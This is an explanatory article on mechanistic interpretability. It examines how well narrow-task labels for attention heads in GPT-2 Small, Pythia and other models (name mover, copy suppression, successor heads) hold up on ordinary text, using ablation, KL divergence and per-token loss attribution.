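# Testing a narrow-task explanation of an attention head on ordinary text

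## Attention heads, narrow tasks and the effect to be explained

An attention head is a unit of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, that moves information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Many of the founding studies used GPT-2 Small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, which has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers, or 144 in total. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, often name a head after its apparent function, as in "name mover head" or "induction head". The name usually comes from work on a narrow task, which is a restricted set of prompts, most often made from a template. Ordinary text is far more varied than any template, so the name is only a hypothesis about what the head does there. Researchers have developed several ways to measure how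 much of the head's effect on ordinary text the name explains.

### How a head contributes to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in GPT-2). At each position the model produces a number called a logit for every entry, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If one token's logit exceeds another's by 3.56, the first token is about 35 times as probable.

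The next-token loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is one half and zero when it is one. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) measured an average loss of 3.047 for GPT-2 Small on 3,000 long documents from OpenWebText, a public stand-in for the model's training data. That average corresponds to a probability of roughly 5% for the correct token.

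Between input and output, each position carries a vector that researchers call the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token at that position. Every layer then takes the current vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. Attention layers, which consist of heads, alternate with feed-forward layers (MLPs), which process each position separately. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into logits. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, drew out what this addition implies for heads: those in one layer work independently, and each adds its own term to the stream. For a single head, the term at position i is

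output(i) = Σ_j A(i, j) · r(j), where r(j) = W_OV x(j)

Here x(j) is the vector that the head receives from position j, and j runs over all positions up to and including i. The attention weight A(i, j) is a number between 0 and 1, and the weights for a given i sum to 1. The result vector r(j) is what the head would write if it put all its attention on position j. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer.)

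The two factors come from different parts of the head. The QK circuit determines which positions the head attends to. Its matrix W_QK produces a score for each pair of positions, x(i)ᵀ W_QK x(j), and a softmax over j turns the scores into attention weights. The OV circuit, with its matrix W_OV, determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. Because the two circuits are separate, two heads can attend to the same word and have opposite effects on the prediction.

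### Tools for taking a head apart

The examples for the remaining terms can all come from one sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small continues it. The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task of finding it is called indirect object identification (IOI).

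A head's direct effect is the part of its effect on the final prediction that does not pass through later layers. If the head's output, multiplied by the output matrix, adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", the head's direct effect on "Mary" is 2. A head that only changes where later heads attend has an indirect effect. The logit lens applies the same output matrix to an intermediate state of the residual stream. If "Mary" has the highest logit when the lens is applied after layer 9, "Mary" is the model's provisional prediction at that layer.

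To find out what a head contributes, researchers remove it, or "ablate" it. The crudest way is to set its output to zero. But later layers may rely on the head's average output as a roughly constant input, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. Zeros can also push the network into states that never occur in normal operation. Using average values reduces this risk, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). Mean ablation therefore replaces the head's output with its average over a set of texts, so later layers receive that average instead of a vector that favours "Mary".

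The choice of texts matters because an average keeps whatever the texts have in common. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same template and three unrelated names, which preserved the information that a name comes next but erased which name. An average over ordinary text would erase both. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text.

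Resampling ablation replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another, randomly chosen text. For example, it might replace the head's output on the Mary sentence with its output on a weather report. The substitute is a real output rather than a blend, but it carries information from the weather report that can shift the prediction in a new direction.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the altered model's predictions differ from the intact model's. If the intact model gives token k the probability p(k) and the altered model gives it q(k), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of p(k) log(p(k)/q(k)). The divergence is zero only when the two models give identical probabilities. If the intact model gives "Mary" 0.8 and "John" 0.2, and the altered model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.19. KL divergence registers any shift in the probabilities, helpful or harmful,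 whereas a change in loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next.

### Name movers and the heads that oppose them

Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Researchers still use the task, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), partly because a one-token answer is easy to score and partly because they can compare their results with a lot of earlier work.

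To find the heads with a direct effect, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output with its output on the same sentence with the names changed to three random ones. They let the change reach the logits only along routes that avoid other heads. These routes could include later feed-forward layers, so the direct effect they measured is slightly broader than the one defined above. The replacement lowered the logit difference sharply for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero. These heads attend strongly from the end of the sentence to the indirect object, with an average weight of 0.59, and copy it to the output.

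The copying is also visible in the weights. The researchers took the vector at a name, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and then by the output matrix, and checked whether the same name's logit was among the five highest. It was more than 95% of the time for these three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called the three heads name mover heads.

Swapping the outputs of heads 10.7 and 11.10 had the opposite effect. It raised the logit difference, so these heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer. They attend to names much as the name movers do, but their OV circuits lower the name's logit rather than raise it. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, they scored 98% on the copying test, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues named them negative name mover heads and speculated that they help the model hedge,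 which would limit the loss when a confident prediction is wrong.

The evidence for "negative" is good, but the evidence for "name" is much weaker, because every prompt contained names and the word to copy was always a name. Such prompts can't distinguish a head that suppresses names from one that suppresses any word the model is about to repeat. Results in an appendix to the same paper already pointed to the broader interpretation. The researchers fed the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again, a sequence with no grammar and no indirect object. Most of the name movers still raised the logit of the correct next token, and the negative heads still lowered it. McDougall and colleagues later explained 10.7's behaviour on both kinds of prompt as copy suppression, in which the head lowers a token's score when earlier layers predict it and it already appears in the text.

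Head 10.7's label is too specific, whereas head 0.10's label describes an unknown share of what the head does. On the two-name sentences, head 0.10 attends from the second mention of "John" back to the first, so Wang and colleagues classed it as a "fuzzy" duplicate token head, one that marks repetitions. It did not stand out on the repeated random tokens. On OpenWebText, it attended strongly to the current token and, when that token was a repeated name, to an earlier occurrence. The label therefore holds for repeated names, but the inspection was qualitative and did not measure how much of the head's work they account for.

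Such mismatches seem to be common in newer models too. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 over a broad range of text and concluded that a head's behaviour there "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests". This conclusion is based on earlier work and a handful of case studies, not a systematic count. One of the heads studied has several unrelated functions, only one of which was previously known. Another answers multiple-choice questions, but its real function appears to be broader. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text was a multiple-choice question, which is unsurprising because such questions are rare.

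### From a label to a percentage

Cases like these establish that labels go wrong without establishing by how much. Getting a number takes three runs of the model over a corpus of ordinary text. The first, with the model intact, provides the reference predictions. In the next, the researcher removes the head and records the damage, either as a rise in loss or as KL divergence from the reference. Averaged over the corpus, this damage is the head's whole-corpus effect, and it is the quantity that the hypothesis has to account for. The last run uses a keep-only ablation, which deletes everything the head does except the hypothesised mechanism. If the mechanism is most of what the head does, most of the damage should disappear:

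effect explained = 1 − D_keep / D_remove

D_remove is the average damage from removing the whole head, and D_keep is the average damage that remains under the keep-only ablation. McDougall and colleagues used this form of the formula, measuring damage as KL divergence. They averaged before dividing, so passages where the head has little effect barely influence the result.

Suppose that removing a head does average damage of 0.010, measured as KL divergence or increase in loss. If the keep-only ablation does average damage of 0.003, the effect explained is 70%. At 100%, the keep-only ablation does no damage on average; with KL divergence, this means that its predictions are exactly those of the intact model. At 0%, keeping the hypothesised part works no better than replacing it with an average output. The value is negative when the keep-only ablation does more damage than removing the whole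 head. For example, keep-only damage of 0.015 gives −50%. This can happen when the deleted part normally offsets the retained one. The value cannot exceed 100% with KL divergence, which is never negative, but it can with loss if the keep-only model predicts better than the intact one.

The denominator must be chosen carefully because other heads may compensate for a missing one. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which they called backup name movers, had taken over the copying. Damage measured after such compensation understates what the head was doing. For their baseline, McDougall and colleagues removed only the head's direct effect, which leaves the input to later layers unchanged, so those layers have no change to compensate for.

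A remove-only ablation deletes the hypothesised mechanism and leaves the rest of the head intact. Its result need not mirror that of a keep-only ablation. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found such a mismatch across a whole model with GPT-2 Small's architecture. He ablated single feed-forward units and single channels within heads, which are smaller components than heads. Removing thirteen components destroyed one prediction, yet eight were enough to produce it when all the others at that position were set to zero.

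Effect explained measures how much of the head's effect the hypothesis covers. This is different from how often the hypothesis applies, which is the number of passages where the head does what the hypothesis describes. A head might perform the described function at only one position in fifty but have nearly all its effect there. Another might perform it almost everywhere, but so weakly that most of the damage from removing the head comes from losing its other functions.

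Running the same keep-only ablation on heads that nobody expects to contain the mechanism also tests whether the explanation is specific to this head. An ablation that spares a large part of any head's output will give a high percentage for every head, and the percentage then reflects a lenient test more than a correct hypothesis.

Li and Subramani (2026) show in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that an explanation can look good but fail on specificity. They studied circuits, sets of components that together carry out a task, for six tasks in five models. When the components were whole heads and MLP layers, removing a task's circuit did clearly more harm than removing a random set of the same size and make-up in five of the six tasks, so by the usual standard those circuits mattered. But removing a different task's circuit did nearly as much harm as removing the task's own, with an average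 difference of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy for one method of finding circuits and 5.4 for another. Much of the overlap between circuits was in MLP layers, so the result does not apply directly to single heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, where Li and Subramani examined the shared components individually, the few attention heads among them also had general-purpose roles.

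## Collecting the passages where removing a head hurts most

A head's effect over a whole corpus is an average over a very large number of predictions, and the head may matter for only a few of them. One way to check a head's label is to find those few predictions and read the passages where they occur.

The researcher runs the intact model over a corpus and records the loss at every token, then repeats the run on the same text with the head removed. Subtracting one loss from the other gives a change for each token:

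Δ(t) = loss at t without the head − loss at t with the head

A positive Δ means that the head helped the model predict that token. The researcher sorts all the tokens by Δ, samples from the top of the list and checks each passage against written conditions that state what the hypothesis requires. Without written conditions, a reader who already has a hypothesis can find support for it in almost any passage.

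McDougall and colleagues used this procedure on head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, using text from OpenWebText and removing the head by mean ablation. On average, the head has very little effect. Removing its direct effect raised the loss, which was about 3, by 0.0102, and cutting its routes through later components raised it by 0.0016. But the effect is concentrated in a small share of completions, where a completion is the model's prediction of one token given the text before it. The 5% of completions where the head had the greatest effect accounted for half of its loss-reducing effect across the dataset. The head therefore reduces the loss on an average completion in that group about 19 times as much as on an average completion outside it.

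The researchers sampled from this 5% and counted a completion as copy suppression if it met all of these conditions:

1. **Prediction.** The logit lens, applied to the input of head 10.7, shows a token from earlier in the passage among the ten most likely next tokens.
2. **Attention.** That earlier token is one of the two to which the head attends most.
3. **Suppression.** The same token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most.

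Eighty percent of the sampled completions qualified. One passage reads "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess" and continues with "passwords". Earlier layers predict "Adobe" instead. Head 10.7 attends back to "Adobe" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "passwords". In a passage about a tourist area in Beijing, the head suppresses a second "Beijing" after "A university in", where the next word is "Northeastern". It also suppresses a second "cocaine" after "successfully stopped cocaine and", where the next word is "alcohol".

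None of the three suppressed words is a person's name, so the "name" in "negative name mover head" describes the prompts better than it describes the head.

### What the 80% counts

The 80% is a share of completions, and the corresponding share of the loss could be different. Suppose 80 of the 100 completions in a sample qualify. If the other 20 each have three times as much effect on the loss, copy suppression accounts for 80 units out of 140, or 57%. If they each have a third as much, it accounts for 92%. A researcher could calculate the share of the loss by adding up Δ over the qualifying completions and dividing by the sum of Δ over the whole sample.

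The sample also leaves out half of the head's loss-reducing effect. Even if the count and the share agree within the top 5%, copy suppression there accounts for only 40% of the total effect. Copy suppression could explain all or none of the half outside the sample, so its overall share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. The head may well do something different on those other completions, since a function with small effects almost everywhere would not show up at the top of the ranking. Narrowing the range requires a measurement over the whole corpus, such as the keep-only ablation McDougall and colleagues used to explain 76.9% of the head's effect, measured as KL divergence.

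"Half" is ambiguous here because head 10.7 is harmful on almost as many completions as it is useful. "Loss-reducing effect" could mean the total over the completions where the head helps, as the range above assumes, or the net total after subtracting the harm. If it means the net total, the half outside the sample is also gains minus losses, and both may be large.

### Choosing passages by their outcome

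Sorting by Δ selects passages partly by which word happens to come next. Suppose the model gives "Adobe" a probability of 10% and "passwords" 45% with head 10.7 in place, and 28% and 36% with the head removed, while the remaining tokens keep their relative proportions. If the next word is "passwords", removing the head raises the loss by 0.22 and the passage ranks high. If the next word is "Adobe", the loss falls by 1.03 and the passage ranks near the bottom. The head has the same effect on the model's prediction in both cases, and the KL divergence is about 0.10 in both.

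Sentences from the narrow task that gave the head its name tend to fall at the bottom of this ranking. In these two-name sentences, head 10.7 lowers the logit of the correct name, so removing the head usually makes the right answer more likely. A sample from the top 5% would contain few such cases, and someone who read only that sample might conclude that the head's function is to correct mistakes. Copy suppression is a better description because it also covers the cases where the head hurts the prediction, but this ranking gives no evidence about them.

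Such mixed effects are normal. McDougall and colleagues found them in almost all heads in layers 9 to 11, most of which have a harmful direct effect on more than 25% of completions. Heads 8.10 and 9.5 are harmful on most completions, though beneficial on average. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an Anthropic study of a one-layer transformer, describes the same pattern at a much finer scale. A single connection between interpretable parts of the model typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. The researchers define a connection's helpfulness as the average change in loss when they remove it. They needed a lot of data to establish even the sign of that average, and used a billion tokens for a random sample of connections.

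The same study separately scores how much each connection changes the predictions, for better or worse, using an estimate of KL divergence. A researcher could also sort passages by KL divergence, which would bring together those where head 10.7 helps and those where it hurts, and then look at the loss within each group.

The ranking also depends on how the researcher removes the head. If the researcher removes head 10.7 entirely, head 11.10 receives the prediction that 10.7 would have suppressed and often suppresses it instead, since it also performs copy suppression. The damage then shrinks in the passages that support the hypothesis, so they rank lower. Removing only the direct effect of 10.7 avoids this problem. McDougall and colleagues measured the link between the two heads by changing only what later components received from 10.7. The loss rose by 0.0016, but by only 0.0008 when 11.10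 still received its original input.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of compensation is already present in the intact model because some components constantly counteract an earlier signal and stop when it is removed. They tested this by varying the strength of a signal in small steps. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for name completion, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach responded in proportion to the change, and all seven counteracted the signal.

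Their work also raises a difficulty with mean ablation. They measured how much of the signal separating a true statement from a matching false one remains after an intervention, and found that replacing a neuron's activity with its average over a dataset removed different amounts on different prompts. If the same is true of whole heads on ordinary text, a high Δ partly reflects how unusual the head's output was at that token. A token where the head's output equals its average will show no change, however much the model relies on that output.

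### How strict the conditions are

The prediction condition is the easiest to meet. Only one of the ten candidates, out of about 50,000 tokens, has to appear earlier in the passage, and in a long passage words like "the" and "of" nearly always do. Such words don't qualify automatically, because the attention and suppression conditions must hold for the same token, and function words are among those that head 10.7 suppresses least. The attention condition sets no minimum weight, so a token can rank second with a very small share of the head's attention.

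The suppression condition would be hard for a randomly chosen head to meet, but head 10.7 usually meets it when it attends strongly to an earlier token. McDougall and colleagues took pairs of positions in OpenWebText where the head gave the earlier position more than 10% of its attention, without regard to the loss. In 78.24% of the pairs, the earlier token was among the ten that the head suppressed most.

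The 80% therefore needs a base rate for comparison, but none is reported for randomly chosen completions. If 8% of random completions met the conditions, copy suppression would be ten times as common where the head matters most, which would closely link the behaviour to the head's usefulness. If 70% met them, the conditions would describe how the head usually behaves and explain little about why those passages rank high. The 78.24% figure suggests the base rate could be substantial, but it leaves out the prediction condition and covers only pairs with strong attention.

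Applying the same conditions to a random sample would partly answer the question. Applying them to the bottom 5% of passages, where removing the head helps most, would be a sharper test. If copy suppression is the head's main role, it should also be common in these passages, with the head suppressing the right word.

The conditions can also be too strict, because the head also suppresses related words. In 42% of the pairs with strong attention, the earlier token was among the ten most suppressed but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a related word, such as the earlier token's plural or another form of the same verb. One passage mentions "America's private prisons" and later reaches "the biggest private", where the incorrect completion is "prison". The head can suppress "prison" even if that exact word has not appeared earlier, but a strict reading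 of the prediction condition requires an exact match. Some of the 20% that failed may have failed for this reason, so 80% is not necessarily too high, even though a top-ten cutoff is loose.

### Choosing passages by a trigger or a category

A researcher can also examine every position where the hypothesis says the head should act, rather than selecting positions by how much removing the head hurts. McDougall and colleagues did this when scoring heads in other models. They kept the positions in OpenWebText where the token that the logit lens ranked most likely to come next had already appeared in the text. At each position, they measured the head's direct effect on that token's logit, counting only the contribution the head moved from the token's earlier occurrence.

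Selecting positions by the trigger ignores the next word, so it includes passages where suppression hurts the prediction and passages where the head fails to act. It can show how reliably a head behaves as predicted, but it can miss behavior that the hypothesis doesn't cover. If head 10.7 had a second function unrelated to copying, the positions chosen by the trigger might never reveal it, though it could appear at the top of a ranking by loss.

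Luger and colleagues find induction heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 by using literal repetition as the trigger. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If "A B" occurred earlier and the current token is "A", the head attends to "B" and predicts it. They score each head by its average attention at literal repetitions in ordinary text. This score does not track heads that match words by meaning or sound, because the trigger requires identical tokens. Their tool for reading passages ranks examples by attention rather than by loss, so it can show passages where the head attends strongly but hardly affects the prediction.

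Two other papers from 2026 measure the same per-token change in loss as the ranking method, but average it over groups fixed in advance. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* replaces the outputs of selected heads with their averages over natural text and records the change in loss on 10,000 educational web documents. It averages the changes at each position across documents, which shows whether the heads matter more as the context grows. These averages include harmful cases, but they cannot show which kinds of passage produced the effect.

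*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) comes closer to testing a function. It examines a cluster of heads that write information about position, and removes only the 20 dimensions of their output that carry most of this information. This raised the loss by 0.0117, compared with 0.0003 for removing the same dimensions from other heads in the layer and 0.0011 for removing 20 random dimensions. The loss rose by 0.028 when the predicted token was inside a number, 0.016 when it began a word, and 0.002 when it was punctuation, but fell by 0.006 when it continued a word. These categories give every kind of token a comparison group, which the top-5% sample lacks, and they reveal a case where the removed dimensions were harmful. They are still coarse, since a category like "inside a number" may contain several different behaviours.

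### Anti-induction and heads in other models

Earlier work on induction heads also found anti-induction heads, which do the opposite. When a sequence repeats, they attend to the token that came next the first time and lower its logit. Copy suppression predicts this behavior, even though it looks specific to repetition. Induction heads predict the repeated token, which is already in the text, so a copy-suppressing head lowers its logit.

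McDougall and colleagues tested the connection by giving heads from several model families two scores. The anti-induction score measured how much a head lowered the logit of the correct token in repeated random sequences. The copy suppression score measured how much it lowered the logit of the correct name in two-name sentences. They found a strong correlation among heads with positive scores on both, but gave no coefficient. In the 2023 version of the paper, head 10.7 had the highest value of both scores.

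The correlation supports a common mechanism, but it covers only heads that suppress the right answer on both tasks. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the name-completion score with the score from ordinary text described above, they found heads that performed only anti-induction or only copy suppression. No head had a clear suppressing effect on one measure and a clear copying effect on the other.

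The general reading of head 10.7 also matters for another narrow task, in which the prompt contains a false statement and the model can either repeat it or recall the fact. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) describes earlier work suggesting that some heads favour the fact by suppressing the false statement. If these heads suppress copying in general, they should also suppress a true statement in the prompt, and the paper adopts this as a hypothesis.

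McDougall and colleagues also observed copy suppression outside GPT-2 Small, in models as large as Pythia-6B, although the instances in the openly released Pythia family were weaker. In Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023, they scored heads on ordinary text and found copy-suppressing heads in the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The strongest were heads 26.28 and 30.24 respectively. The direct effects of the Llama-2 heads were much smaller than those in the smaller models, which the researchers took as a sign that models with more heads spread the behaviour across them. The scores show that these heads suppress copied tokens, but they don't measure how much of any head's effect on the loss comes from doing so.

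On name completion, the heads' direct effects were smaller still in both Llama-2 models, and the heads did not divide into those that raised the correct name and those that lowered it. McDougall and colleagues concluded that these models complete the sentences in a qualitatively different way, perhaps without attending directly back to the name. A search that relied on two-name sentences would therefore have missed negative heads that can be found using ordinary text.

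More recent work finds variation in smaller models too. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) looked for suppressing heads in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each model, it selected the head whose mean ablation most weakened the preference for the correct name over the repeated one. The selected heads attend to the second occurrence of the repeated name, with average weights of 0.934, 0.336 and 0.527 respectively, and help by lowering that name's score. Head 10.7 lowers the correct name's score instead, so removing it strengthens the right answer, and this search would have missed a head like it.

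Even models with the same architecture can differ. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-2 Small with five models of the same design that Stanford researchers trained on OpenWebText from different random seeds. At a sufficiency threshold of 0.95, the smallest set for name completion had four heads in OpenAI's model, chosen from 14 candidates, and two or three in the others. A label based on a narrow task in one model may therefore not hold in a retrained copy, even on the same task.

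## Dividing a head's loss reduction among behaviours

Sorting tokens by Δ, the rise in loss when the head is removed, and counting the qualifying passages near the top treats a large gain and a small one alike, and it leaves most of the corpus unread. Per-token loss attribution avoids both problems. The researcher computes Δ for every token in a sample of text, assigns each token to one behaviour by a fixed rule, and adds up the gains in each class:

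share(c) = (sum of Δ over helped tokens in class c) / (sum of Δ over all helped tokens)

A token is helped if its Δ is above zero. Tokens that fit no rule go into an unclassified group, whose size shows how much the list of behaviours fails to cover.

### A head that counts upwards

*Successor Heads* (Gould et al., 2023) used this method on head 12.0 (L12H0 in the paper) of Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 attention heads. Head 12.0 is a successor head, meaning that it raises the score of the next item in an ordered series, such as days, numbers, months or letters. Given "Monday", for example, it raises the score of "Tuesday".

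The narrow task consists of such series, and the successor score measures a head's performance on it. The researcher takes a token from one of the series, passes its embedding through the model's first feed-forward layer, and multiplies the result by the head's OV matrix and then by the output matrix. The successor score is the fraction of tokens for which the correct successor gets the highest value among the candidates. The calculation uses neither text nor the QK circuit, so a head could score well without ever attending to a number.

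Ameisen and Batson (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, repeated the analysis on an 18-layer model at Anthropic. They compared only the scores of ordinal tokens with each other, so a head could pass even if an unrelated word scored higher. The best head passed on about 80% of tokens and the next on about 60%. They then ran the model on full series such as "1 2 3 4 5" and mean-ablated each head in turn. The three heads that looked best from their weights ranked first, third and fifth by how much ablating them lowered the correct successor's logit. The heads ranked second and fourth were in much earlier layers and may work by providing input to the later ones.

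*Successor Heads* reports such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, and *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that they emerge at similar points in training across Pythia models of different sizes. But a series of weekdays is as artificial a prompt as a two-name sentence. Ameisen and Batson left open whether the heads in their model also increment lists or years, or help with ordinary prose such as "The next day, Tuesday".

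### The successor head on ordinary text

Gould and colleagues drew 128 random 512-token contexts from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, code, papers and other text, which gave about 65,000 predictions. At each prediction, they mean-ablated only the head's direct effect.

They looked at two groups of predictions. In a winning case, removing head 12.0 raises the loss more than removing any other head in the model. In a loss-reducing case, removing it raises the loss at all, however slightly. After reading examples, they settled on four behaviours and gave each a rule that a program can apply:

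- Succession: one of the five tokens to which the head attends most belongs to an ordered series, and the correct next token is its successor.
- Acronyms: the correct next token is an acronym whose last letter is the first letter of the token to which the head attends most. An example is "OSD" when the head attends to "Defense".
- Copying: the correct next token is itself one of the five most attended tokens.
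- Greater-than: the succession rule fails, but the correct next token comes later in a series than one of the five most attended tokens, as "third" does after "first".

The shares for head 12.0 came out as follows.

| Behaviour | Winning cases | Loss reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | 43.4% | 38.2% |
| Acronyms | 23.8% | 10.8% |
| Greater-than | 18.9% | 10.5% |
| Copying | no separate share | 11.7% |
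| Unclassified | 14.0% | 28.7% |

Succession is the largest named behaviour in both columns, but its share is less than half in each. The narrow task did not reveal the acronym behaviour, which has no obvious connection to counting. Gould and colleagues describe the head as polysemantic, meaning it performs several unrelated functions in different contexts, and the acronym share is the best evidence for that.

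The case for treating greater-than as a separate function is weaker. In Ameisen and Batson's best successor head, "1" raised the score of "2" most but also raised "3" and "4", while tokens earlier in the same list almost always lost score. A head with that pattern will help whenever a number is followed by a larger one, through the same mechanism that produces succession. If head 12.0 behaves the same way, succession and greater-than belong in one class, which accounts for 48.7% of the loss reduction and 62.3% of the winning cases.

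The columns probably differ because of the other 383 heads. Many heads in a language model copy, so head 12.0 may often reduce loss by copying but rarely be the head that reduces it most. Few heads reduce loss as much as it does on acronyms. The cases where head 12.0 reduces loss more than any other head therefore indicate what it does that others don't, and the loss column is closer to what it does overall.

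The scope of "overall" is uncertain. The title of the chart behind the loss column refers to the most loss-reducing cases, but in the text Gould and colleagues describe the total loss reduced over all contexts. They also describe their example passages as a random sample in the text but as a top five in the caption. The text's description of the chart seems more likely to be right, because the unclassified share is twice as large as among the winning cases, and a set that includes thousands of tiny gains should contain more cases that fit no rule. But a moderately wide selection of strong cases could produce the same increase. If the title is right, 38.2% applies only to the cases where the head reduces loss most, and the share over all loss-reducing cases could well be lower.

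The sample of 128 contexts is also small for a quantity this uneven. Tokens within a context are not independent, and one context with a long numbered list could supply much of the succession total. A researcher can check how much this matters by repeatedly drawing 128 contexts from the sample with replacement and recalculating the shares each time. If succession's share ranges from 25% to 50% across the draws, the estimate is too imprecise to report as 38.2%.

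### Overlapping rules and chance matches

A token can satisfy more than one rule. In a timetable that repeats the days of the week, the correct next token might be "Tuesday" while the head attends to both the last "Monday" and an earlier "Tuesday", which satisfies the rules for both succession and copying. Since the shares add up to 100% (apart from rounding), each token has to be counted in a single class, so its loss reduction goes to whichever matching rule the program tries first. If tokens satisfying both rules account for 6% of the loss reduction and were all counted as succession, trying copying first would lower succession from 38.2% to 32.2% and raise copying from 11.7% to 17.7%. Reporting the overlap as a separate class would avoid having to choose between the two rules.

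Greater-than is the only one of the four whose definition excludes another class outright. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a different set of patterns, such as word starts and repeated sequences, and counted a token under every pattern it fitted. Their percentages for a dataset can therefore add up to more than 100, so they are suitable for describing the data but not for dividing a total into shares.

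A rule can also match by accident. Suppose "the" is among the head's five most attended tokens at 30% of positions, and 4% of next tokens are "the". If the two are unrelated, the copying rule will match at 1.2% of positions, or nearly 800 times in 65,000 predictions, whatever the head is doing. Like the attention condition for head 10.7, the rule sets no minimum attention weight. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, which can leave the other four tokens in the top five with one or two per cent each.

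Greater-than is the loosest rule of all on text full of numbers. Suppose a head attends to five numbers, and that these and the next number are all different and drawn at random from the same range. The next number is larger than at least one of the five unless it is the smallest of the six, so it meets the size condition five times out of six. In a table of prices, meeting that condition would therefore be almost no evidence of what the head does.

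Baker and colleagues partly guard against this by counting a token as continuing a repeated sequence only if it follows the previous token at most 5% of the time in general text, and by excluding common words such as "the" and "in". They also report how often each pattern occurs in the underlying data, as a background rate. A similar control for head 12.0 would apply the same rules to five random earlier positions instead of the attended ones. If the copying class still received 8% of the loss reduction, copying would not be needed to explain most of its 11.7%.

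Some fixed rules make the opposite mistake and group together uses of a token that a head treats differently. Baker and colleagues found a head whose responses to the token "to" fell into two distinct groups, one for the English word and one for pieces of LaTeX commands, which are used to typeset formulas. Another head separated the slash in a web address from the slash in "either/or" constructions. A class defined by the token alone, or by a broad category as in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, would average over differences like these.

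### Tokens where the head does harm

The denominator contains only tokens where the head lowers the loss, but heads can also make a model perform worse. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) removed heads one at a time from a translation model and measured the change in BLEU, a score for how closely the output matches a human translation. Removing one head lowered the score by 0.53, while removing another raised it by 0.24.

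Within a single head, the gains and harms can be large compared with their difference. Baker and colleagues found an extreme case using susceptibility, which measures how a head's effect on the overall loss varies together with the loss on one token when the head's weights change slightly. For one head in a two-layer model, the positive values on general web text summed to 128,026 and the negative values to −130,095, leaving a remainder of less than 2% of either sum. On code from GitHub, the sums were 171,561 and −145,342. Susceptibility differs from the loss change under ablation, and the two hardly correlated in the heads and datasets that Baker and colleagues compared. Their sums therefore can't be used to estimate the harm done by head 12.0, but they show that large positive and negative values can nearly cancel.

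An invented example illustrates how much the shares can depend on the harmful tokens. Suppose a head saves 100 units of loss over a corpus and adds 50 elsewhere, divided by the four rules like this:

| Class | Loss saved | Loss added | Net | Share of saved | Share of net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succession | 40 | 2 | 38 | 40% | 76% |
| Acronyms | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10% | 18% |
| Copying | 12 | 10 | 2 | 12% | 4% |
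| Greater-than | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10% | 12% |
| Unclassified | 28 | 33 | −5 | 28% | −10% |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 100% |

Netting nearly doubles succession's share and reduces copying's share to almost zero. The unclassified share becomes negative, so the shares in the column are no longer parts of a whole. A negative share means that the model would do better on those tokens without the head.

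The 76% overstates succession's share, however, because every rule refers to the correct next token. When the head attends to "Monday" and promotes "Tuesday", but the text continues "Monday morning", the succession rule does not apply, since "morning" is not the successor of anything. The added loss is counted in the unclassified row even though succession caused it. If 20 of the 33 units of added loss in that row came from promoted successors that failed to appear, succession added 22 units in total and its net saving was 18. Its share of the net saving is then 36%, and the unclassified share rises from −10% to 30%.

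So netting alone does not fix the method. The rules would also have to classify tokens by what the head promotes, for example by whether the token whose logit it raises most is the successor of a token it attends to. Such a rule classifies "Monday morning" and "Monday, Tuesday" the same way, so the harm is counted against the behaviour that produced it. The existing rules are better suited to Gould and colleagues' question of where the head is useful.

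Whether to subtract harms from gains depends on what the researcher wants to explain. The net figure matches the head's effect on loss across the whole corpus, since tokens where the head increases loss lower its average benefit. The gross figure counts only the gains, and it is more stable when gains and harms nearly cancel, because dividing by a small net total magnifies errors. Publishing the gains and harms separately for each class would let readers calculate either figure.

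### Whether the named mechanism produced the gain

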